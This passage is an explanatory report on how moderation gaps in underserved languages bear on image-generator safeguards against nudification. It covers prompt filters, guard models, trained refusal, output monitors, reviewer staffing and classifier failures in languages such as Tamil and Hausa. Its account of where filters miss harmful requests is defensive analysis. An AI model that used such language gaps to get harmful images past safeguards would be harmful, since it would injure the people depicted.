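# What moderation failures in underserved languages predict about safeguards against AI image abuse

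## How social media moderation and image-generator safeguards work

Content moderation is how a social media company decides which posts stay up and which come down. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, also includes handling appeals and explaining the rules to users in its definition. Companies that offer image generators, which are AI systems that make or alter pictures on request, have a related task. Their safeguards are measures to prevent, detect or remedy abuse of the system.

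Social media moderation is older than image-generator safeguards, and in many languages it has worked poorly. People who post in Burmese, Tamil, Kiswahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua have had few reviewers who know their language, weak automated tools and poor ways to complain. The question is whether that record predicts how well image safeguards will protect people who do not use English.

A man in Chennai might copy a colleague's photograph from her public profile and ask an image generator, in Tamil, to show her undressed. A man in Kano might make the same request in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. The outcome depends on whether the software that screens the request understands his language, and whether any software examines the picture itself. If the picture spreads, the response to her complaint depends on whether someone who can read it has the authority to act.

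He is attempting nudification, the use of AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexualised image. It is a form of image-based abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate or degrading images of a person without consent. The older form of this abuse needed a real intimate picture, but Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026) point out in *Geographies of Hope* that the synthetic form needs only publicly available images, so almost anyone with a photograph online is exposed. They cite a 2023 count by the firm Home Security Heroes, in which 98% of 95,820 deepfake videos were pornographic and 99% of the victims were women.

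Huang and colleagues argue that where patriarchal norms are strong and legal protection is weak, accountability tends to shift from the offender to the victim. They describe fakes aimed at women politicians and journalists in Ghana, Namibia and Senegal, and the killing of an 18-year-old woman after a manipulated photo of her beside her boyfriend went viral. They do not describe the photo as containing nudity. Software that looks for bare skin would miss a picture without any, and recognizing the danger takes someone who knows what the picture means in the place where it circulates.

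### Underserved and low-resource languages

An underserved language is one whose speakers get less protection from a company than their number would suggest, whatever the cause. A low-resource language is one with too little good digital text to train language technology well. Many underserved languages are also low-resource, but a company can have plenty of text in a language and still employ hardly anyone who reads it, a problem that more data would not fix.

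Tamil has more than 80 million speakers, but Elswah and colleagues still class it as low-resource. They attribute the lack of data for such languages partly to the priorities of technology companies, which have seen speakers of these languages as less commercially valuable. About 64% of websites are in English, though only 16% of the world speaks it. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) rank languages in *Lost in Translation* by the volume, quality and diversity of their text. English comes first by several orders of magnitude, and Spanish, Chinese and German also have enough text to train models. Russian, Hebrew and Vietnamese rank in the middle. Amharic, Cherokee and Haitian Creole have almost no text, and what exists may be mistranslated web pages, Wikipedia or religious writing.

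Companies try to get round this by training multilingual models on dozens or hundreds of languages at once, hoping that patterns learned mostly from English will carry over to languages with less text. These models sometimes outperform models built for a single language, but they can also carry over wrong associations. In an example from Nicholas and Bhatia, a model might link the word for "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word can be an insult. A safety filter with that flaw would miss the insult.

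Real messages are also messier than training text. Many multilingual people routinely code-mix, meaning they use two or more languages in one message, such as a Tamil sentence with English nouns. Code-mixing is easy to confuse with algospeak, users' term for deliberately altering words to get past moderation. Both may cause errors in a filter trained only on tidy text in one language, but people who mix Tamil and English usually aren't trying to evade moderation.

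### The path of a reported post

Meta runs automated tools on each new post on Facebook and Instagram before anyone complains. Meta (2022) describes separate models for recognising what is in a photo and for understanding text. According to Elswah and colleagues, platforms in general use three kinds of tool. Keyword filters look for words on a list. Classifiers use past examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Hash matching reduces a picture to a short numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures the company already wants to remove.

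When a user reports a post that got past these checks, the report may never reach a person. Meta says that if its software can assess the post, it automatically takes action or leaves the post alone. Meta ranks the remaining posts for human review by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The company adopted this ranking because reviewers had been spending most of their time on user reports, many of them about harmless posts. This implies that a fake picture shared among forty people in one town would rank low on spread, however much damage it did there, and would need to rank high on severity to be reviewed soon.

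Each reviewer works through a queue of such posts. Meta's *How review teams work* separates posts that a reviewer can judge by looking, such as a photo containing adult nudity, from posts that require context, such as bullying, where much depends on how the people know each other. Meta says it sends the second kind to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise, but Elswah and colleagues also describe moderators who read Tamil posts in machine translation.

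The reviewer removes the post, leaves it up or escalates it. Escalation means passing a report from an automated system to a person with the language, context and authority to act on it. A front-line reviewer may know the language but lack the authority, so Meta has specialists on its operations and policy teams for hard cases. Meta also uses the reviewer's decisions to train its software. A language with few reviewers should therefore produce few new examples for the classifiers, which would make the software worse too. This is an inference from how the system works, and nobody has measured it here.

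The last step is the appeal. Facebook first let users appeal decisions about individual posts in 2018, a change it announced in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*.

People do a shrinking share of this work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools on trial use large language models. Image generators also rely on large language models to screen requests, so social media moderation and image-generator safeguards are becoming more alike.

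### The path of a request to an image generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), which covers the tests and safeguards for one of its image models, describes the company's checks in order. Other providers may arrange theirs differently.

Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policy, and the system rejects it if it breaks the policy. This works as a prompt filter, a classifier that reads a user's written request and blocks it if it looks harmful. In *Not Safe for All*, an audit of how image-generator safeguards treat dialects of English, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested several such filters. One was a small classifier that scores each prompt and counts anything above 0.5 as toxic, and another measures how close a prompt is to a set of harmful concepts. They also tested OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text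 separately for each category of harm. Another design is the guard model, a language model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies each message against a policy the developer writes, so changing the policy requires no new training (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*).

Trained refusal is a model's learned habit of declining harmful requests, as distinct from a separate filter around the model. When OpenAI (2025) tested an earlier image generator, it scored the system first with only prompt and output blocking, then with the chat model's own refusals added. In the 2.5 card, however, OpenAI uses "refusals" for the policy check that comes before generation. If a model gives no harmful output only because it failed to understand the request, it has not refused, and the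 protection lasts only until the model gets better at the language.

OpenAI uses a monitor model that processes both text and images to check everything the user supplies, including uploaded photos. It evaluates the photo and prompt together because a holiday photo and a short instruction may each look harmless alone. If the request is not blocked, the same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. Some developers also intervene during generation. One method in the audit by Kim and colleagues adds a learned safety signal to the encoded prompt, and another steers the image away from harmful content.

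An image check, in the strict sense, is a classifier or matching system that examines the picture rather than the words. OpenAI uses both against child sexual abuse material, with hash matching for images already on file and a classifier for new ones. A new nudified image matches nothing on file, so only a classifier can catch it. Matching becomes useful once someone has reported the image and a company has stored its fingerprint, because the system can then detect attempts to repost it.

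Once an image leaves the generator, OpenAI's remaining safeguards mark its origin with a standard metadata record called C2PA and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. These can help show that an AI tool made the image, but they don't record consent. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to company figures reported by The Next Web, and staff could not review them all. If a fake gets through and spreads, somebody has to notice it and report it to the provider or to the platform where it is circulating. Reports to the platform join the queue described above.

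### How the parts match

| Social media moderation | Image generator | What it has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filters and text classifiers | Prompt filter, including guard models | Words |
| No counterpart | Trained refusal | Words, and any uploaded photo |
| Hash matching and image classifiers | Checks on the uploaded photo and the finished picture | Pixels, though some monitors use the request too |
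| Reviewer's queue and escalation | Staff who follow up flags and complaints | Needs a person who knows the language |
| Report and appeal | Complaint to the provider or to the platform | Needs a person who knows the language |

Social media moderation tools and image-generator safeguards match more loosely than a table makes it look. A text classifier on a social network checks what a person wrote for other people, and in a harassing post the abuse is in the words. A prompt filter checks an instruction to a machine, which can be short and neutral in tone even when the resulting picture is harmful. A classifier that does badly on Tamil insults is therefore a reason to worry about a Tamil prompt filter, but the two tasks differ enough that the filter needs its own test.

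Safeguards on image generators also have an advantage over text moderation because they can check a picture, however the request was worded. A check that uses only the pixels works the same whether the user wrote in Hausa or English. The size of this advantage depends on the design. OpenAI trains its monitor to reason about the intent of the prompt as well as the image, which helps with ambiguous edits but means the prompt's language can again affect the result.

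Image generators can be trained to refuse requests because they make the pictures. Social media moderation has no counterpart to this safeguard, since a network such as Facebook does not write its users' posts. The moderation record therefore offers no direct evidence of whether trained refusal holds up from one language to the next. Predicting that requires tests of the models themselves.

### True and false positives

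A filter's true positive rate is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

In a made-up example, a prompt filter receives 1,000 requests in English, 100 of them harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful requests and 18 of the 900 harmless ones, so its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. It then receives 1,000 requests in Tamil with the same mix and flags 60 harmful and 90 harmless ones, so its rates are 60% and 10%. In Tamil, the filter misses more harmful requests and wrongly flags more harmless ones. Kim and colleagues measure such a gap by subtracting the rate in standard English from the rate in the language variety being tested, which here gives −30 percentage points for true positives and +8 for false positives.

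Neither rate means much alone. A filter that blocked every request in Tamil would have a perfect true positive rate, but Tamil speakers could not use the image generator. Averages can also hide poor performance in one language. If English requests outnumber Tamil ones by nineteen to one and the share of harmful requests is the same in both, the filter's overall true positive rate is 88.5%, and a company looking only at that figure would see little wrong.

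### Requester, person depicted, person reporting

Missing a harmful request hurts the person in the photograph, while flagging a harmless one, such as a request for a birthday card, hurts the user who made it. Language can affect the person making the request, the person depicted and the person reporting the image, and most confusion on this subject comes from failing to distinguish these roles.

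The prompt filter and the trained refusal have to handle the language of the person requesting the image, and the language of the person depicted plays no part in whether the generator makes it. A woman in Leeds who speaks only English is therefore exposed to a weak Hausa filter if someone who writes Hausa has her photograph, and a Tamil speaker benefits from a strong English filter if the man targeting her writes in English. Concluding that Tamil-speaking women are less safe because the Tamil filter is weak requires assuming that abusers mostly target people who share their language. That assumption is plausible for classmates, colleagues and former partners, but no test of a filter can confirm it.

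The person reporting an image may be the woman in it, her sister or a stranger who recognised her. That person's language matters when they file the complaint, when it is reviewed and on appeal. Reviewers can look at the picture without a translation, but they may need one to understand who the woman is, that the image is fake, that she never agreed to it and what her family may do if they see it. A provider could train its prompt filter on excellent Tamil data and still have nobody who can read that complaint, and hiring Tamil-speaking reviewers at a platform would not stop the generator from misreading Tamil requests.

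## Human reviewers: who reads which languages

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who could read Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation. In 2015 it had four for about 7.3 million users in Myanmar, or one for every 1.8 million. The company had no staff in the country.

Two years later Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated it as the internet. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission did not determine how far the posts had caused the violence and asked for an independent examination of the question. Myanmar is therefore weaker evidence than people often claim. Four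 reviewers could not have enforced Facebook's own rules in Burmese, but nobody knows how many attacks better enforcement would have prevented.

By June 2018, Reuters found, about 60 people at an operation run by the consultancy Accenture in Kuala Lumpur were reviewing posts by Myanmar's 18 million Facebook users, or one reviewer for every 300,000. That was a fifteenfold increase in about three years, so a shortage of Burmese speakers is unlikely to explain why there had been so few reviewers before. Even with the extra reviewers, Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos in August that attacked the Rohingya or other Muslims.

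In Ethiopia, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a university professor, in November 2021, after Facebook posts had named him and made accusations against him. His son sued Meta in Kenya the following year, alleging among other things that the company employed too few reviewers for Ethiopia's languages. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

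*Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, argues that companies employ too few reviewers in some markets because they neglect those that bring little profit. The *Series Editor's Preface* to Janny Leung's book *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* makes the same argument about minority languages in general. For years critics had little evidence for this beyond leaked documents and insiders' testimony, because companies rarely published how many reviewers they had for each language.

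### Reviewers per million posts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months on their moderation teams, including the languages their moderators know. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to compare these counts across platforms. The researchers covered YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn and averaged each company's reports from summer 2023 to autumn 2024. If a company listed no reviewers for an EU language, the researchers counted zero.

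The number of moderators for a language means little on its own, because people post far more in Spanish than in Maltese. The law does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate, as *Trading nuance for scale* points out, so the researchers had to estimate volumes themselves. For X they used 375 million tweets from one day in September 2022, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the language of each item, and the researchers corrected for the software's errors using labels from native speakers. The ratios below cover only X and YouTube, because the researchers had no volume estimates for other platforms.

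YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some reviewers for nearly every official EU language, but smaller platforms had large gaps. According to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, about 16 million people in the EU, or 14% of X's EU users, had no reviewer for their national language. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users (16%) and 7 million Snapchat users (7%). The languages X had no reviewers for made up, on average, 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official. The rest were in other languages, which X may have covered.

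For languages that had reviewers, the researchers compared the number of reviewers per post with that for English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which they group as languages spoken mainly in the Global South, had on average 55% as many reviewers per post as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. YouTube had more reviewers per post for most other EU languages than for English, with Spanish and Portuguese as the notable exceptions.

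X had roughly 27 reviewers for every million English posts a day. At 7.5% of that rate, Portuguese, Arabic and Spanish together would have about two reviewers per million daily posts. Separately, Portuguese would have 2.4 (9% of the English rate), and Arabic and Spanish would have 1.9 each (7%).

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, so 27 reviewers would read 21,600 a day and two would read 1,600. It also estimates that 0.29% of tweets are hateful, averaged over eight languages, or 2,900 in a million. If software picked out exactly those posts, the English team of 27 could read all of them several times over in a day, while a team of two could read just over half. Reviewers also have to handle other kinds of harmful content.

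### What the ratio leaves out

English is only a point of comparison here. The researchers warned that 27 reviewers per million posts "tells us little about whether this level of staffing is sufficient". Their ratio can also mislead when the numbers are small. On X, only German and Bulgarian had more reviewers than English relative to the volume of posts, and Bulgarian had just one. Its ratio was high because so few people post in Bulgarian, but one person cannot cover both day and night or give a second opinion on their own decisions. Italian had about as many reviewers as Bulgarian for 78 times the content.

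Languages may also differ in how much abuse they carry, and a language with half the abuse might reasonably have half the reviewers. The 2026 work by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues allows a rough check. In samples of 45,000 tweets per language, native speakers found 114 hateful tweets in English, 199 in Spanish, 162 in Arabic and 97 in Portuguese. Adjusting for these rates would make X's staffing look worse for Spanish and Arabic, and only slightly better for Portuguese. The counts are small and come from one day, and because they cover hate speech, they don't measure how often people share sexualised fakes in each language.

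Reviewer counts also don't measure how often reviewers use machine translation or how well it works. A reviewer who knows no Arabic can use it to read an Arabic post in English. Translation probably works better for a plain threat than for an insult that depends on local usage.

*Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, noted that some platforms drew attention to moderation functions that don't depend on language. In cases of image-based abuse, spotting nudity needs no translation but establishing consent may, so the ratio probably overstates the gap at the first review and understates it later.

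Reviewer counts also depend on how a company records its staff's languages. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2025 lists 1,275 reviewers, of whom 1,117 (88%) have English as their primary language, 15 have Spanish and 5 have Portuguese. A second table lists another 41 people with Spanish and 22 with Portuguese as a secondary language, all of them already in the total. The first table alone therefore leaves out most of X's Spanish-speaking reviewers. Its seven primary languages account for the entire workforce, though the staff handle reports from all over the world. Japanese has no row, although it made up a fifth of all original tweets on the day in 2022 that the researchers studied. X may have no Japanese-speaking reviewers, but it seems much more likely that it files them under English.

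### Does more staff mean more enforcement?

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues approached this in two ways and got different answers. They first simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early popularity, and reviewers read from the top of the list. They gave each language the number of reviewers X reported in autumn 2023, assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech, and had three people read each reviewed tweet. In this simulation, moderation prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "remained effectively unmoderated". German needed about 1,000 reviewers to reach a high level of protection and Arabic at least ten times as many, partly because of tweet volume and partly because the software ranked Arabic hate less well.

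The researchers then checked how many of the hateful tweets had been removed from Twitter, now X. Five months after the sample day, 20.4% were gone, though users may have deleted some themselves. Removal was unrelated to language, and the rate was no higher for English, which had far more reviewers than any other language. The researchers caution that hateful tweets are so rare that their test could have detected only a large difference between languages. The staffing figures also date from a year after the sample, when X had already cut its workforce.

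The subject of a tweet mattered much more. Twitter was 29 percentage points more likely to remove a scam than a neutral tweet, and 17 points more likely to remove adult content. For hate speech the difference was close to zero. Enforcement in a language therefore seems to require reviewers who know it, but a company can employ them and still do little about a category of abuse. The adult-content result is mildly encouraging for victims of sexualised fakes, but the annotators worked only from the text of tweets, and most adult content on Twitter was not abuse of anyone.

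Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would cost an estimated 7.9% of the company's annual revenue, if reviewers were paid 20 dollars an hour for English and that rate were adjusted to local prices elsewhere. German alone would cost about 21 million dollars. These estimates assume a slower and more careful review process than platforms probably use. The cost is high for all eight languages together but modest for a single language of German's size, which was 0.7% of tweets.

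### The 2026 reports

Before 2026, each company used its own format and categories for transparency reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports on a common template, covering July to December 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), from the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, examines those of eight platforms. None of the eight has reviewers for all 24 official EU languages.

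| Platform | Official EU languages with a reviewer (of 24) | Reviewers who speak Danish |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (shared team) | 23 | 25 |
| YouTube | 23 | 24 |
| TikTok | 22 | 11 |
| Snapchat | 13 | 56 |
| LinkedIn | 12 | 0 |
| X | 9 | 0 |
| Pinterest | 8 | 0 |

The number of languages a platform covers is a poor guide to how many reviewers it has for each. Snapchat covers only about half of the languages, but its Danish-speaking reviewers have increased from 15 in 2023 to more than any other platform has. TikTok covers 22 languages but cut its Danish-speaking reviewers from 27 to 11 over the same period. Facebook and Instagram together have 2,961 reviewers who speak Spanish and 1,923 who speak Portuguese, but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. Differences in population explain some of this gap but, in the centre's view, not all of it.

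Meta's large Spanish and Portuguese teams also don't fit the earlier pattern neatly, since those two languages did badly on both X and YouTube. It is impossible to say whether they do badly at Meta without knowing how many posts are in each language, many of which presumably come from Latin America.

The new rules did tighten one requirement by letting a company count a reviewer under a language only if that person has reached level B2, the fourth of six steps on the European scale of language ability. X listed 12 official EU languages in its own report for April to September 2025 and nine under the common template, and the stricter threshold may account for part of the drop. But some platforms count a person who speaks Danish, Swedish and English once under each language, and few say whether their reviewers work full time. Meta also revised its count of Danish-language reviewers for late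 2023 from 6 to 25 after the centre's first study appeared.

Companies must also report how accurate their automated tools are in each language, which would help outsiders judge whether software makes up for missing staff. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that Facebook and Instagram supplied the figures for all 24 languages and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest left them out.

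TikTok's total number of reviewers for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), a summary of the company's report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

EU law also affects which languages have public data on reviewers. Most platforms report only on the EU's official languages, so their reports cover Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Tamil, which has more than 80 million. Burmese, Kiswahili and Quechua are also missing.

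### Inside the review offices

For the languages that the EU reports miss, the fullest evidence comes from people who moderate content in them. Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months studying four of these languages: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. They surveyed more than 560 social media users and interviewed content moderators, digital rights advocates, language activists and technology company staff. For the Tamil study, Bhatia and Elswah surveyed 147 frequent users in India and Sri Lanka and held 17 interviews. Samples like these can show how moderation goes wrong but not how often. People with a grievance may also be more likely to respond, and the sponsor campaigns on digital rights.

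Platforms outsource much of their moderation (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025, *Inside content moderation*). One contractor, Sama, reviewed Facebook posts from an office in Nairobi until 2023. Outsourced reviewers work for a different company from the people who write the rules. A reviewer who notices that a harmless word has become a threat may have to persuade a team leader, then the contractor, before anyone at the platform hears of it.

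Contractors also recruit by a language's official name, which can hide a mismatch between the dialect a reviewer knows and the dialect of the posts. Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian Arabic differ a great deal from Gulf Arabic, and speakers mix in French and Amazigh words. Moderators in the region told Elswah and colleagues that they had to judge posts in Arabic dialects they did not understand well. In a transparency report, each of them would count as an Arabic reviewer. Kiswahili varies between Kenya and Tanzania, and Quechua is a family of varieties whose speakers can't always understand one another, so a single reviewer per language would leave the same gap. The wording of insults about a woman's honour can change from one town to the next.

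The moderators also described low pay, high daily targets and constant exposure to disturbing material with too little psychological support. This is testimony, but X's own figures support one likely consequence, turnover, since about a third of its reviewers had been in their current role for less than a year. High targets leave reviewers little time to look up unfamiliar words, and those who leave take their knowledge of local slang with them. A platform can absorb the loss of one of 1,117 English reviewers, but if its only Bulgarian reviewer leaves, it has to rebuild that knowledge from scratch.

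### The same jobs at an AI company

The maker of an image generator needs people who know its users' languages, even though there is no public feed to review. Red teamers attack the system before release to see what it will produce. Data labellers mark requests as harmful or harmless to train the prompt filter. After release, abuse investigators follow up on flagged accounts and complaints.

Labelling training data for a filter takes far less labour per user than moderation does, which is a reason to be less pessimistic about image safeguards. A social network needs reviewers roughly in proportion to what people post, but a prompt filter trained on enough good Hausa examples can screen the millionth Hausa request with almost no extra human work. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had three native speakers each read 45,000 tweets in their language, or 135,000 judgments per language. At 100 judgments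 an hour, that would take 1,350 hours and cost about 32,000 dollars at the highest wage the team paid. A large AI company could afford that for a hundred languages.

The sum is optimistic in several ways. Abuse is rare in ordinary text, so those three readers found only 84 hateful tweets among their 45,000 in Indonesian, too few to train a filter. Readers also disagreed fairly often, with an agreement score that averaged 0.47 across the eight languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team covered only languages that already had an academic hate speech dataset, and finding examples and qualified labellers would be harder in Hausa or Quechua. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more data would not be enough, because the usual ways of building language models suit English and handle text that mixes languages badly.

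Red teaming is similarly cheap, since a few fluent people can try many requests in a week. A tester who relies on machine translation is a poor substitute because the translated requests will be tidy and formal, unlike real users' requests.

Investigators are different, because their workload grows with use. If one in a million of the 3 billion images made each week with OpenAI's tools led to a complaint that needed a person, the company would have 3,000 cases a week, in whatever languages its users and the people in the pictures speak. Investigation is the part of an AI company most like a moderation office, and it is where the moderation failures of X and Facebook are most likely to recur.

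Outsiders cannot check whether AI companies have reviewers who read these languages. Meta discloses that it has two reviewers who speak Latvian, for example, but the public cannot find out whether OpenAI has an investigator who reads Hausa. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the large services that publish moderation reports, up to August 2026, and includes no stand-alone chatbot or image generator. Google reports on YouTube and Search, and Meta on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp Channels, but neither the Gemini app nor Meta AI has an entry.

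Developers do publish some of this information voluntarily. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it disclosed that more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had tested the model. Most developers disclosed less, but OpenAI did not say how many red teamers spoke each language or which of them had tried to produce sexualised images. The disclosure also covered only testing before release. Figures for labellers and abuse investigators are even harder to find.

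## Text classifiers, from social media posts to image prompts

In most languages, a text classifier makes the first decision about a post and often the only one. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (Lien and Vishwanath, 2025) reports that Facebook had hate speech classifiers for more than 40 languages in 2019, but that they covered only four of India's 22 official languages. Companies at that time generally trained a separate classifier for each language and each type of harm. *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) describes a switch since then to large multilingual models, which companies train somewhat further for moderation.

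Under the older system, a language without a classifier had no automated protection, so the gaps were easy to count. They are harder to see with a multilingual model, which returns a result for every language, including those it handles poorly. Companies don't always disclose their coverage either. TikTok would not tell the Christian Science Monitor which African languages its moderation tools cover, as Chamisa (2026) notes in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*. Chamisa has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that builds moderation tools for African languages.

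### How a classifier is built

A company building a classifier for sexual harassment in Tamil comments would collect comments, pay people to label them, split the text into pieces that a model can process, and train the model on the pieces and labels. It would then choose how high a comment must score before the software acts.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Farhana Shahid and two colleagues interviewed 22 specialists who detect harmful content or build language tools, most of them for Tamil, Kiswahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Some had worked on user safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. They described failures at every step up to and including training. Their accounts explain how errors arise but do not measure how common each is.

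The problems start with collecting text. Meta, X and Reddit have restricted outside access to posts, and TikTok offers its research access only to people in the US and Europe. Researchers who copied posts with open-source tools found that the tools often mistook code-mixed text and romanised text (written in Latin letters instead of the language's own script) for English. A Tamil dataset built this way loses many of the messages closest to how people ordinarily type.

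Companies can use their own data, but interviewees said companies still fill gaps with machine translation, old dictionaries and religious books. Quechua researchers complained about Bible translations and colonial-era texts. Abusive language also changes faster than these sources. Around the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people spread hatred with the Kiswahili word for "spots", and by the 2022 election they were using words from a popular song. A classifier trained only on posts from the first election would probably have missed the newer words.

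Labelling adds further errors. A Tamil researcher said that the gig workers companies recruit to label data, who are mostly male, would rate comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as harmless. His own team included survivors of harassment, who recognised such comments as part of a wider pattern of abuse against Indian women. Annotators can also disagree because a word's meaning varies by region. One interviewee cited a word that means "I could not recognize you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another. Training usually requires a single label for each message, so the classifier learns one region's meaning and applies it everywhere.

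The next step, tokenisation, splits text into pieces called tokens. Most tokenisers look for strings of letters that often occur together. This suits English, which has short words and a great deal of text. Quechua, Tamil and Kiswahili express in one word what English expresses in several. For example, one Quechua word means "they will definitely speak", and its three parts mark the verb, the future tense and the emphasis. A tokeniser trained on little Quechua may cut the word in the wrong places, and the model then learns from meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist told the interviewers that results improved significantly with a tokeniser that followed the grammar.

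Some systems also reduce words to their roots before training. In Tamil, this can wrongly turn a word for nipples, which is common in sexual harassment, into a root meaning "sprout", so the classifier lets the message through. Tools that standardise spelling have a similar weakness because people stretch words for emphasis online. The Tamil words for "mother" and "yes" look the same once stretched, although "mother" appears in gendered insults. Large language models generally skip these steps but still depend on tokenisers.

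Code-mixing causes problems at several steps of text processing. Software has to identify the language before it can apply that language's rules, and interviewees said it often cannot tell Tamil mixed with English from Kannada or Telugu mixed with English. Tools that mark nouns and verbs work poorly on the mixed text people actually type if they were trained only on pure Tamil.

A model can learn the wrong lesson from unbalanced training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two problems that arose while developing an open guard model. In early tests, a model trained only on English missed harmful requests far more often in translation than in English. The developers then translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It rated a Chinese sentence saying the weather was nice as almost certainly unsafe. Including harmful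 and harmless examples in every language fixed both problems.

The last step is to set a threshold. A trained classifier gives each message a score, and the company decides how high a score must be for the message to count as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless speech. Using one threshold for every language works only if a score means the same thing in each.

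In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, which is missing from the classifier's list of training languages. With the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged 42% of the French sentences and 58% of the Portuguese ones. At the same threshold, it missed 54% of hateful sentences without slurs or swearing in French and 25% in Portuguese.

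### Missed abuse and removed speech

Weak classifiers in underserved languages also take down harmless speech, though public debate tends to focus on the abuse that stays up. Facebook's tools for finding terrorist content in Arabic misclassified posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa, according to an internal document that Lien and Vishwanath cite. In one case, the software flagged an Egyptian broadcaster's criticism of a cleric as promoting terrorism. Nicholas and Bhatia describe a classifier trained on only a few examples of one Arabic dialect. It misclassified words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which led to the mass removal of posts by and for LGBTQ Arabic speakers.

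Raw removal counts are weak evidence of either kind of error. TikTok removed about 592,000 videos from Kenya in the second quarter of 2025 and attributed most of its removals there to automated systems, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those videos broke the rules. Chamisa explains that when software cannot process a language, it relies on other signals, such as user reports and what is visible on screen. A former TikTok moderator in Kenya described doing much the same with videos in languages he did not know. He usually left a video up if it looked harmless and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had. This method leaves up an abusive video shared in a small private circle, and it lets an organised group get a harmless video removed by reporting it.

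Companies can also translate a post into English and judge the translation. A leaked Facebook document showed that the company used Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could judge borderline posts. Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin items from that document and asked people whether each broke rules on hate speech, violent content, nudity or sexual solicitation. People in the United States saw the machine translation, and people in Taiwan saw the original. After removing careless respondents, the researchers had 175 people in the English group and 88 in the Mandarin group.

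Respondents who read Mandarin were more likely to object to three of the four items, though one of these differences was small enough to be chance. Google Translate had turned a phrase meaning "you go die" into "Monkey", so the English readers never saw the threat. More people objected to the fourth item in English, where the translation began with the word "Die", than in Mandarin.

The study is small, and its two groups differed in country as well as language, so some of the gap may reflect differences in what Americans and Taiwanese people find offensive. A third group reading a good human translation would have helped to separate those differences from the effects of machine translation. The "Monkey" item is clear without that comparison, because no reviewer could have found a threat in its translation. Machine translation has improved a good deal since Facebook produced these examples,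 so the study is better evidence of how moderation of translated posts fails than of how often it fails today.

### Prompt filters and English dialects

A prompt filter follows the same steps as a moderation classifier, so it should have many of the same faults. Kim and colleagues tested this within English, the language with the most training data.

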